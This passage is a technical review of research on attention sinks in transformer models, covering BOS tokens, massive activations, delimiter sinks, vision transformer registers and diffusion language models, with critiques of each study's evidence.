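Because the first token can attend only to itself, Ruscio and colleagues describe its path through the layers as a closed system. In simplified form,

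x_0^(ℓ+1) = F_ℓ(x_0^(ℓ))

Here x_0^(ℓ) is the first token's residual stream before layer ℓ, and F_ℓ stands for everything the layer does to it. No other token appears on the right-hand side, so the first token's residual stream doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and neither do its key and value in any head.

A BOS token in first position therefore contains no information about the text. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and compared the BOS vectors. The standard deviation between prompts was exactly zero at every layer they measured, even though the vector's length in Llama grew from 1.1 to about 594. The second token's vector did vary. The BOS result was expected, since any variation would have meant a bug.

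Without a BOS token, the vector at the first position can identify the text's first token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits of information, however long the text is.

The argument also covers later positions if all the tokens up to them are fixed. Many chat models place the same template before every conversation. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Yoo and colleagues found the sink at index 2, just after the start. If the tokens up to that point are the same in every prompt, the sink's state is too. The argument doesn't cover a BOS token moved into the text, because the tokens before it can vary. When Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to position 16 in Llama-3.2-3B, it had massive activations from layer 1 on, but it could also attend to the 15 tokens before it.

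### What varies from one reader to the next

A constant sink sends different amounts to different tokens. In each head, token i receives A_i0 v_0. The value vector v_0 is fixed, but the weight A_i0 depends on token i's query and on all the keys it can attend to. In the toy head, "cats" receives 0.8 times the marker's value vector, or (0, 0.08), and "sleep" receives 0.7 times it, or (0, 0.07). These are multiples of the same vector, so they differ only in scale, and the marker doesn't cause that difference.

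That number can still be informative. Suppose the sink's exponentiated score in some head is 8, each word that matches the query adds 2, and all other words add almost nothing. With no matching words, the sink gets nearly all the attention. With one it gets 80%, and with four, 50%. If the matching words have short value vectors and the sink has a longer one, the length of the output shows how many words matched. This information comes from the matching words' keys, but cutting attention to the sink would destroy it, so damage from such a cut doesn't prove that the sink contained anything about the text.

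The weight can also depend on position. If all scores are equal, the tenth token gives the first token 1/10 of its attention, and the hundredth gives it 1/100. Ruscio and colleagues argue that the fixed BOS vector is one source of absolute position information in models whose rotary encoding covers only relative distance. They measured the share of variation in attention scores that absolute position explains after accounting for distance. For the first five positions in Llama-3.2-3B, with the causal mask removed, this share was 0.115, and it fell to 0.068 when they replaced the initial BOS vector with a random token's.

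This evidence is fairly weak. Removing the mask lets BOS attend to the whole text, so its vector in this experiment was no longer independent of the text. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the first token's vector at every layer, the figure rose to 0.147. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token lowered the average over all positions by 8%, while switching off as many randomly chosen heads lowered it by 17%.

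### A signal that stays the same

If the sink's value vector is long enough to affect the output, attending to it adds nearly the same vector to every token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a bias, the constant b in a layer that computes y = Wx + b. They split a head's output into contributions from the tokens with massive activations and from all other tokens. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the first part was nearly identical for all tokens. Su and colleagues list this "implicit attention bias" separately from the no-op theory, but the two theories differ mainly in the length of the sink's value vector.

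The comparison with a bias is only approximate. A token that gives the sink 30% of its attention receives a third as much of the signal as one that gives it 90%. A layer with 32 heads also adds 32 fixed vectors, each scaled by the token's attention to the sink in that head, so the total can point in different directions for different tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest activations over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. The top magnitude was 2,557 in Llama-2-7B (standard deviation 141) and 1,278 in Llama-2-13B (standard deviation 15). The texts presumably began with different tokens, because a BOS token at the start of each would have made the first token's activations identical. If so, the models turned different first tokens into nearly the same signal, which agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B.

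They then changed these few activations at the layer where they first appear and let the model continue as usual. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |
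| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The second row is good evidence that the models don't use the small variation between texts. The third row is harder to interpret, because zeroing the massive activations removes the sink's special key along with the signal. Heads that should be nearly off then add unwanted content, as they do when the sink is evicted from memory. Yoo and colleagues found that zeroing the sink's large channels in Qwen2.5-Omni cut accuracy on AVHBench from 71.6% to zero, but this result is ambiguous for the same reason.

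Changing only the value vector avoids this problem. When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in every head of Qwen3-8B, the MMLU score fell by 25 points. Because the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones, its value could contain at most the first word of the question. The model therefore probably lost a fixed signal that the heads with weaker sinks relied on.

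Yoo and colleagues found more direct signs of such a signal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the more attention a head gives the sink, the more closely its output lines up with the sink's value vector (correlation about 0.7). They rotated the head outputs of other tokens further towards that vector without changing their lengths. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on OmniBench, a set of questions about images and sound, from 40.2% to 40.9%. Rotating towards the value vector of a random video, sound or text token lowered accuracy to between 36% and 37%.

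So no other direction can substitute for the sink's. But it is doubtful that adding more of it helps. The gains on four benchmarks were 0.4 to 0.9 points, about as large as the differences between repeated runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, two of the four scores fell slightly.

### Probes for topic and identity

Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether sinks contain information about a text's topic. They used 64 Wikipedia passages, split evenly among four topics and cut to 256 tokens each. At each layer and position, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the topic from the token's residual stream. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

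At the strongest sinks, the probe was right 21.9% of the time. It did best, at up to 41.5%, at positions that received well under 1% of the attention. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that sinks do not aggregate content.

The conclusion is right for BOS, but it already follows from the mask, so the probe adds little. The strongest sinks in the comparison are all from Qwen-2.5-3B and the best content positions are all from Mistral, so the comparison is between models as well as between positions. With 64 passages, the standard error of a guessing probe is about 5 percentage points. Guessing gets 27 of the 64 right, or 42%, about once in 500 tries. Mistral has 32 layers and 256 positions, which gives 8,192 places to probe, so some would reach that score by luck.

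Ruscio and colleagues' other results show how noisy the probe is:

| Model | First token | Topic accuracy at first position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random uncommon token | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | BOS | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | Random uncommon token | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | First token of the passage | 36% |

A BOS token's vector is the same in all 64 passages, and a random token is unrelated to the topic, so a probe can't learn the topic from either. Probes on them still score 31% to 34%, so Qwen's 36% isn't evidence of topic information. Its 21.9% in the other comparison doesn't rule it out either, because the first word of a passage could carry a slight hint of the topic that a probe this noisy would miss.

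#### Passing on the first token's identity

Qwen has no BOS token, so its first token varies between prompts, and the sink can at least transmit which token it is. To test this, Ruscio and colleagues built 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded the outputs of strongly sink-attending heads at position 64. They reduced each head's output to the direction in which it varied most, then measured how much of that variation the first token's identity explained (R², where 1 means all of it). Three heads in layer 5 gave usable results, with R² values of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.17. The heads gave the first token 98–100% of their attention.

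The low third value is odd. Only the first token varied between prompts, so any difference in any head's output must come from that token, and a perfect probe would reach 1 every time. The shortfall is probably due to the probe's limitations. The description of the tokens is also puzzling. Ruscio and colleagues say they drew them from a range of about 19,000, but 300 draws from that range would contain only two or three repeats. A regression on identity can't predict the output for a token missing from its training examples, so an R² of 0.91 requires many repeats and presumably a much smaller set of tokens.

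The basic finding that Qwen's sink can pass on the first token's identity still holds. This is consistent with the sink's nearly constant key, because a value matrix with small entries for the massive channels could make the remaining small differences between first tokens relatively large.

Comparing a head's outputs across texts gives a rough idea of how much of that output is fixed. Ruscio and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of each head's outputs at position 64 for different passages. For the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token, the average was 0.66 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.49 in Mistral. For the 10% that attend least to it, the averages were 0.14 and 0.06.

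Suppose each output is a fixed vector f plus a vector c that depends on the text, with the c vectors at right angles to f and to each other. The expected cosine similarity is then

|f|² / (|f|² + |c|²)

On that assumption, the fixed part accounts for about two thirds of the squared length in Llama's sink heads and half in Mistral's. Some of the fixed part may come from sources other than the sink, such as a component that all ordinary words share. In Qwen, where the first token varies, the top tenth of heads averaged 0.40 and the bottom tenth 0.49, so sink heads were no more consistent than others.

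### Swapping and removing the signal in a robot model

If a sink sends a fixed signal, replacing its value vector with one from another input should change almost nothing, while removing it may change a lot. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Its input starts with a BOS token, followed by image and language tokens. It uses these to produce 50 actions at a time by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The robot carries out the first five actions before the model plans again.

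BOS looks like a typical sink here. In layer 1, counting from zero, the action tokens give it 78% of their attention, compared with 1% for the image tokens and 11% for the language tokens. Its value vector has length 0.73 in that layer, while the median is 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for language tokens.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the planned actions changed for 15 starting situations, then ran 250 simulated attempts at five household tasks, such as closing a fridge.

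| Change to BOS | Median change in actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 |
| Value from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |
| Attention to BOS removed | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |

Starting from different random noise changes the actions by about 0.33. Zeroing one short value vector per head had about 70% of that effect, so a short value vector isn't always negligible. Replacing the vector with the corresponding one from another observation had about 1% of the effect of different noise. The replacement changed 34 outcomes, 17 from success to failure and 17 from failure to success, which is not many more than the 27 that differed between two runs of the unmodified model.

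Under a strict causal mask, the swap would have changed nothing. The small change suggests that BOS in this model can attend to the observation but takes in little information from it. If so, training produced a nearly constant sink even where the mask didn't require one.

The gain in success is less certain than the contrast between swapping and zeroing. In a second run, zeroing raised the number of successes from 114 to 129, which could be chance (p = 0.058), and halving the value raised it to 128. On five reversed tasks, such as opening the fridge, successes rose from 99 to 118. All of these runs used the same trained model. Zeroing the value also increased the differences between the 50 planned actions by 38%, so the signal may have damped the robot's movements. But Zheng and colleagues found no link between the strength of the BOS value and the size of the actions in a second version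 of the model, and they leave the cause open.

Removing attention to BOS disturbed the layers' immediate outputs almost twice as much as zeroing the BOS value, yet it changed the final actions far less. This is also unexpected, because removing the attention should do more damage if BOS mattered mainly as a place to put unneeded attention. Nobody has explained how later layers compensate.

### Letting BOS attend to the prompt

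Two groups tested what happens when BOS can attend to the rest of the text. *BOS Summary* removes the mask for BOS in one layer while the model processes the prompt, so each head's output for BOS in that layer is a weighted average over the whole prompt. All other tokens keep the usual mask, and the model needs no further training. BOS becomes an integration hub for that prompt, and in later layers the other tokens can use the information collected in it.

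The change does put content into BOS. *BOS Summary* tests this by trying to match the BOS vector of each of 500 prompts to the average vector of that prompt's other tokens. At the best layer, the match was correct for 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% expected from guessing.

The effect on performance is smaller. The table gives each model's average accuracy on four benchmarks. All the methods used chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The middle column shows ZeroTuning, an existing method that only multiplies the attention to the first token by a constant.

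| Model and input | Chain of thought | Rescaled attention | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images and text | 72.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images and text | 77.3% | 74.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, images and text | 67.0% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, images and text | 72.7% | 71.5% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.2% | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.0% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

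The gains over chain of thought are 1.2 to 1.7 points with images and 4.7 and 2.8 points with text only. All the differences are positive, but the margin of error is considerable. One of ZeroTuning's five possible settings leaves the model unchanged, so ZeroTuning should never do much worse than plain chain of thought. It still lost 1.2 to 2.4 points in three of the models, probably because a small held-out sample doesn't reliably identify the best setting. *BOS Summary* also uses a small held-out sample to choose its layer.

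Part of Llama's large gain also just recovers accuracy lost to the chain-of-thought prompt. On RACE, a reading test, Llama scored 83.3% when it answered directly, 78.6% with chain of thought and 84.0% with BOS Summary, which is less than one point above its direct answers.

#### Content or a weaker sink

Once BOS contains content, it also becomes a weaker sink. Its share of attention fell by 2 percentage points in Llama and by 52 in Qwen3-VL. The new content may disturb the vector that gives BOS its special key, which would explain the drop. The improvement could therefore come from what BOS now sends or from the attention that other tokens now receive, and *BOS Summary* doesn't separate the two.

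The evidence is mixed on whether the content in BOS is the main cause of the gains. Llama gained the most with the smallest drop in attention to BOS, which supports that explanation. But most of the gain in text-only Gemma comes from MathQA, a set of mathematical problems, where accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.3%. Rescaled attention reached 76.4% there without putting any content into BOS. Accuracy was also nearly flat over much of the network when *BOS Summary* varied the layer at which the mask is lifted. If content were the main cause, lifting the mask later should help less, because other tokens would have fewer layers in which to use that content.

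Yoo and colleagues tried a similar change as part of their method OutRo and found almost no effect. They removed the mask for the sink from the layer where the sink first forms to the second-to-last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.09 to 0.25 points in four comparisons. When they varied the layer, the change ranged from −0.24 to +0.34 points. They describe the gains as consistent, but effects this small could easily be noise.

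Unlike in *BOS Summary*, the sink's head outputs stayed nearly identical after the change, so Yoo and colleagues may have put very little content into it. The choice of layer could explain this. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues measured a BOS vector of length 20 in the first layer and 594 a few layers later. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns the first by about 27 degrees and the second by about 1 degree. Once massive activations are in place, a normal amount of new content barely affects the normalised vector that the next layer uses. Yoo and colleagues started at the layer where the sink forms, while *BOS Summary* could choose any layer. OutRo's tests were also different, using questions about videos, while *BOS Summary* did best on problems that need several steps of reasoning.

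*BOS Summary* also fine-tuned three models on two reading and logic tests, with the change active during both training and testing. These models scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than models with ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, each with a single run. The gain might come from learning to use the content in BOS, or equally from adapting to a weaker sink. A swap like Zheng and colleagues', which gives BOS the summary of a different prompt, would help to decide between the two by showing whether the gain disappears.

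## Delimiters, image patches and registers that may carry content

Unlike BOS, a patch in a vision transformer or a comma halfway through a text can collect information from many other tokens. When such a token acts as a sink, it can pass that information on only if its residual stream stores the information and a later head's value matrix preserves it. Most experiments test only one of these steps.

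### Delimiters that mark a stretch of text

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a role for sinks in the middle of a text, which they call "catch, tag, release" after the way biologists track fish. In an early layer, many tokens attend to the same delimiter, so an attention head adds the delimiter's value vector to each of them as a common tag. The tag stays in their residual streams, where a later layer can use it to pick them out. Zhang, Khan and Papyan accept that the first-token sink may act as a bias or an off switch, but argue that neither role explains why a model would form further sinks in places that depend on the text.

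Their example is a model that has to average numbers. The input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, and the output is the average of the numbers after the separator. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. The second entry is the place for the mark. Two causal attention layers can solve the task:

1. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. A number x has a score of s with the separator and xx′ + 1 with another number x′. If s is large enough, every number after the separator gives it nearly all of its attention.
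2. The value matrix erases the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator sends (0, s). Numbers after it become (x, s − 1). Numbers before it can't attend to it, so they receive (0, 1) from each other and become (x, 0).
3. In the second layer, the last number's score with each token can simply be the product of their marks. Its attention therefore divides evenly among the marked numbers, and the value matrix passes on only the first entry.

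This is what happens to the input "3, 1, separator, 2, 4" when s is 30:

| Token | At the start | After the first layer | Score with the last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| separator | (0, −30) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 29) | 841 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 29) | 841 |

The output is the average of 2 and 4, apart from a tiny error that disappears as s grows. Zhang, Khan and Papyan describe the mechanism as necessary for this task, but their theorem proves only that it is sufficient. They chose weights and showed that these work, which doesn't rule out other solutions.

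In this example, the separator is the sink, and it sends the same vector, (0, s), in every text. The text determines only which tokens receive the vector, which shows later layers where a segment begins. Because the separator attends only to itself, it collects nothing from the numbers and isn't an integration hub, even though half the list depends on it.

#### Evidence from Phi-3

Zhang, Khan and Papyan looked for the same pattern in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. On one prompt, a head in layer 3 had two sinks. When they projected the head's outputs onto their main directions of variation, the tokens grouped by which sink they attended to. The inputs to the feed-forward block of layer 17 showed similar groups.

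The attention weights almost guarantee the groups in layer 3. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token outputs nearly that token's value vector, so two sinks with different value vectors must produce two groups. The groups in layer 17 are more informative because the mark would have had to last for 14 layers. But only tokens after the second sink can attend to it, so the two groups also roughly correspond to an earlier and a later part of the text, which may differ for other reasons. Exchanging the two sinks' value vectors in layer 3 would show whether the groups in layer 17 follow the marks.

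To test whether the model needs these marks, Zhang, Khan and Papyan compressed Phi-3 by half in three ways. Wanda and SparseGPT remove individual weights. OATS, an earlier method by Zhang and Papyan, replaces each weight matrix with the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, which is built from a few directions. The sinks in one head of layer 2 remained after OATS compression but disappeared when the researchers also deleted the low-rank parts of that layer's query, key and value matrices. OATS also preserved a sink in a head of layer 36 that disappeared under Wanda and SparseGPT.

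They then gave the compressed models MMLU questions with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, the three models scored about the same. OATS's lead grew with the number of examples, while the SparseGPT model didn't improve. Zhang, Khan and Papyan conclude that a model uses the marks to keep the examples apart.

These results are good evidence that sinks depend on low-rank structure in the weights, but weak evidence that learning from examples depends on the marks. The three methods change weights throughout the model, so they could also have damaged other mechanisms that help it learn from examples. A better test would leave the weights unchanged and set only the later sinks' value vectors to zero, as Fu and colleagues did for the first token in Qwen3.

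### Do delimiters summarise what came before?

A mark would carry content if it changed with the meaning of the segment. The later version of *Attention Sinks* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) reports that probes can recover meaningful information from the marks, such as whether a statement is true. This is at least possible for a period, which can attend to the whole statement before it. But a successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the information, only that it is present. The later version also introduces a small task in which the catch, tag, release mechanism emerges through training, which is better evidence than a solution with hand-picked weights.

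*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false statements from the attention that sinks receive. The classifier takes only attention maps as input, yet it relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which are unlikely to be no-ops. However, attention to a sink also depends on the queries of the attending tokens, so the signal may come from those tokens rather than from anything the sink contains.

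Sinks that form late may be more likely to carry content. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* covers 11 model families and describes sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers. They attract less attention than BOS and can disappear after a varying number of layers. Researchers had previously described other sinks besides BOS, but those formed at the same layer as BOS and lasted through the rest of the network. A token that becomes a sink halfway through the model has had more layers to collect information from the text, though this doesn't mean it passes any on.

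Chen and colleagues went furthest with the idea that a separator can summarise its segment. Their 2024 method, SepLLM, keeps only the keys and values of the first few tokens, the separators and the most recent tokens. With Llama-3-8B, it cut the stored keys and values by more than half on GSM8K while accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that some content from the dropped tokens survives in the separators. But the recent tokens may include most of what a short mathematical problem needs, and information can also pass between neighbouring tokens over several layers. Replacing the separators' value vectors with those from another text would test more directly whether the separators carry content.

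Clark and colleagues found that BERT's separators attend mostly to separators, which counts against the idea that they store summaries in that model. Attention to a delimiter may therefore retrieve a summary in one model and almost nothing in another.

### Image patches that contain global information

The best-known evidence that a sink can collect content comes from vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, Meta's family of models trained on unlabeled images. They found bright spots in its attention maps, often on plain background, where the tokens had unusually long output vectors. In the largest model, most patch tokens had vectors with lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had vectors longer than 150.

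These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training run, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to appear on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours. A model can overwrite such a patch without losing much information because the patches around it contain nearly the same content.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to test what the outliers contained. The probes identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal patches and 22.8% for outliers. They also reconstructed a patch's original pixels less accurately from outliers. The researchers also chose one patch token at random from each image and trained a classifier to name the image's class from that token alone. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the class token, an extra token that the model uses to describe the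 whole image.

| Token given to the classifier | ImageNet | Places | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patch | 65.8% | 53.1% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 10.8% | 47.8% |
| Outlier patch | 69.0% | 55.1% | 79.1% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 94.1% |
| Class token | 86.0% | 66.4% | 87.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 96.9% |

If a patch of plain background can be used to identify the type of car 85% of the time, it must contain information from elsewhere in the image. The difference between these outlier patches and normal ones is far too large to be noise, unlike the differences in the topic probes on language-model sinks. On ImageNet, however, whose classes cover many kinds of object, an outlier was only 3 points better than a normal patch.

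Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models use redundant patches to store, process and retrieve global information. Their probes support the claim about storage but don't show retrieval, because a probe has access to the token's whole vector, while another token receives only what a head's value matrix passes on.

#### Registers

If the model needs working space, giving it separate tokens should keep it from using patches. Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens with learned starting vectors that are the same for every image. Registers take part in attention like any other token, and the model discards them at the output. The outliers disappeared in all three kinds of model they trained with registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four in their main experiments.

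Registers helped most on tasks that depend on individual patches. In DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the score for labelling each pixel of a scene rose from 46.6 to 47.9. A method for finding objects without labels improved much more, from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. In OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, the same method did slightly worse, falling from 38.8 to 37.1.

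*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that the outliers in an existing model can be moved to an extra token without retraining. The paper traces these outliers to a small set of "register neurons" that write large values into a few patches, much as an early feed-forward block creates massive activations in Llama. Registers added at test time performed about as well as trained ones.

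Registers would protect the patches whether the model uses them to store global information or only to absorb unneeded attention, so their success does not prove either explanation. To decide between the two, we need to know what the heads read from a sink.

### Separating no-ops from shared updates

Fesser and colleagues compare two hypotheses about sinks in vision transformers, the no-op and the broadcast. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector is long enough to matter, and the head adds it to many tokens. This definition requires only that the tokens in one image receive the same update, so the update can be a fixed signal or carry content.

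Their bound on the length of a no-op sink's value vector provides one diagnostic. The other comes from the shape of the update. Suppose every token gives the sink s at least 1 − ε of its attention. If the rows of O are the head's outputs for all tokens, then

O ≈ a_s v_sᵀ

where a_s lists each token's attention to the sink. The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so each row is off by at most ε times the length of the longest value vector. A matrix of this form has rank one, because all of its rows are multiples of the same vector.

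Fesser and colleagues use stable rank to measure how close an update comes to moving every token along the same direction. Stable rank is the sum of the update's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If two tokens receive (3, 0) and (2.7, 0), the stable rank is 1, and if they receive (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 2. A sink counts as broadcast-like if its value vector has normal length and its update has a stable rank near 1. Neither measurement compares one image with another, so they can't distinguish image content from a signal that is the same for every image.

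#### Two small tasks

Both kinds of sink emerge in small models when the task requires them. For the no-op kind, Fesser and colleagues trained a variant of the single-head model described earlier, with a dedicated token that could serve as the sink. Tokens that the head had to leave unchanged gave the sink 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063 after multiplication by the output matrix, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

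Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.50. Removing attention to the sink raised the error to 0.14, because the tokens then had to mix in ordinary values. In related runs, the sink formed fastest when about half of the tokens needed a no-op.

For the broadcast, they trained a model with two layers on lists of 32 random vectors. In each list, the source is the vector that points furthest along a fixed direction u. The model has to add a rotated copy of it to every token:

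y_i = x_i + R x_source

The rotation R is the same in every list, but the source's position and content vary. In one trained model, the first layer did the broadcasting, and each token in the second layer attended mostly to itself. The source's value vector had about the same norm as those of other tokens, and the update had a stable rank near 1.

In another trained model, both layers gave the source more than 90% of their attention. Fesser and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time. In some interventions, they inserted the source's value vector from a second list. The table's last two columns show the distance from the output that would be correct if the first list had the second list's source.

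| Change to the source's value vector | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 | Distance from the swapped answer, layer 1 | Distance from the swapped answer, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Set to zero | 4.37 | 3.07 | 6.88 | 3.15 |
| Replaced with the other list's source | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| Replaced with an ordinary token from the other list | 0.26 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 2.12 |

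The second layer broadcasts content, since substituting a different source makes the output follow the other list. Deleting the source's vector does more damage in the first layer than in the second, but substituting a different source there hardly changes the output. The first layer therefore behaves more as if it sent a fixed signal, possibly because all sources share a large component along u. An attention map or an experiment that only deletes values would not have shown this difference between the layers.

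The second layer's sink sends one token's content to all the others, but the task never requires it to combine information from several tokens, so even this sink isn't fully an integration hub.

### What DINOv2's sinks send

In the large and giant versions of DINOv2, the class token is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in deeper ones. Fesser and colleagues found the same shift in OpenCLIP. Sinks are also specific to certain heads. In the large DINOv2 model, some heads have a sink in nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

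Fesser and colleagues plotted the giant model's sinks by value length and stable rank and found two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, which fits a no-op. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates close to rank one, which fits a broadcast.

They then intervened on the sinks and measured how much the final description of the patches changed. For the broadcast-like sinks, it changed a lot when they set a sink's value vector to zero or removed attention to the sink. An ordinary token's value vector was also a poor substitute. The description changed much less when they replaced the sink's value with its average in that head or with the sink's value from another image. In the heads they tested, these sinks therefore send a largely fixed signal, and Fesser and colleagues accept that "broadcast"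 in their sense need not involve information about the image.

This seems to conflict with Darcet and colleagues' finding that outlier patches can be used to identify a car. Both can be right if the value vector has a large fixed part and a smaller part that depends on the image. Suppose the fixed part has length 5, the varying part has length 1, and they are at right angles. Setting the vector to zero changes it by √26, or about 5.1. Replacing the varying part with another image's, at right angles to the first, changes the vector by only √2, or about 1.4. Replacing the whole vector with an ordinary value vector of length 5, at right angles to both parts, changes it by about 7.1. A linear classifier can ignore the fixed part and identify the class from the varying part.

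The value matrix could also remove the class information altogether. But some content could still get through, because the swaps had a small effect rather than none, and other heads may behave differently.

#### What registers take over

In a version of the giant DINOv2 model with registers, the registers attract nearly all of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks among the patches and the class token. Fesser and colleagues found the same two clusters among the register sinks. Most had short value vectors, like no-ops, and a smaller group looked like broadcasts. So registers probably help the patches in part by giving heads a harmless place to send unneeded attention.

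Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report that registers matter far more than outlier patches. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features, on the eighth layer of the small DINOv2 models. Removing the five most active features reduced the cosine similarity between the model's representation and the original by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for outliers. They also found that the outliers' features related more to texture and background than to objects, unlike the registers' features.

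The result for outliers is weak evidence against global information in patches. Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in DINOv2 models of this size. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patch vectors with the largest norms, which selects patches even when there are no outliers, so they may have tested ordinary patches. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* found high-norm tokens in a small model, but that model was DeiT-III, which, unlike DINOv2, learns from labelled images.

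The result for registers is also hard to interpret as a loss of content. Removing the five least active features did almost as much damage, 47.05%, so the choice of features hardly mattered. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the registers may have caused some of the damage. In a separate test, Varma and colleagues replaced registers with an average vector. Replacing one had almost no effect, but replacing two cut the similarity by about half and left the same five features most active whatever the image showed. Varma and colleagues take this as a sign that registers mainly stabilise the model.

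Engineers can design registers to act as integration hubs. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that takes a sequence of images as input, gives each image its own registers and uses them to gather and exchange information across the sequence. It also keeps the registers for later tasks instead of discarding them. In DINOv2, by contrast, the model learns during training how to use its registers.

### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

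Diffusion language models provide another test of whether a sink with access to the whole input uses it. They start with a text consisting only of mask tokens and replace these with words over many steps, predicting all masked positions in parallel. They have no causal mask, so any token can collect information from the rest of the text.

*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Rulli and colleagues showing that sinks in these models move from step to step. They often fall on mask tokens or white space, and a mask token can't remain a sink once a word has replaced it. Mask tokens must gather information from the context because the model has to use that information to predict the missing words. If sinks generally passed on what they gathered, mask tokens that act as sinks would be a good place to observe it.

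The sinks have short value vectors. Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 normal ones in both LLaDA and Dream while the models solved mathematics and programming problems. The vectors' average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for normal tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. They conclude that the sinks keep the models from mixing tokens too much, which is similar to what Barbero and colleagues argue for BOS.

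These vectors are short but not negligible. If a LLaDA sink of average length receives 90% of a head's attention, it contributes a vector of length 2.1, while other tokens of average length together contribute at most 0.8. The sink makes the head's output much smaller but still supplies most of it. The ratios of 0.31 and 0.40 fall between the limits Fesser and colleagues use to count sinks, which are at most 0.2 for a no-op and at least 0.5 for a broadcast. Because these ratios are averages over many heads, they could also reflect a mixture of no-ops and broadcasts.

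A second experiment by Zhang, Xie and colleagues more strongly supports the idea that the sink mainly serves to absorb attention. They trained diffusion models with an extra token that every other token could attend to but that could attend only to itself. In a 500-million-parameter model initialized from an ordinary language model's weights, the extra token raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.5% on easy science questions and from 35.2% to 48.9% on HellaSwag. It lowered accuracy on one of the eight tests, from 40.3% to 37.8%. The gains were smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The token worked about equally well at the start and end of the text, and adding more of them didn't help.

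The extra token couldn't attend to the text, so its value vector could carry at most a fixed signal. Zhang, Xie and colleagues then forced that vector to be zero in every layer. On the five tests they compared, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the version with a learned value, so the benefit didn't depend on the token passing on any signal.

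## Models that replace the sink

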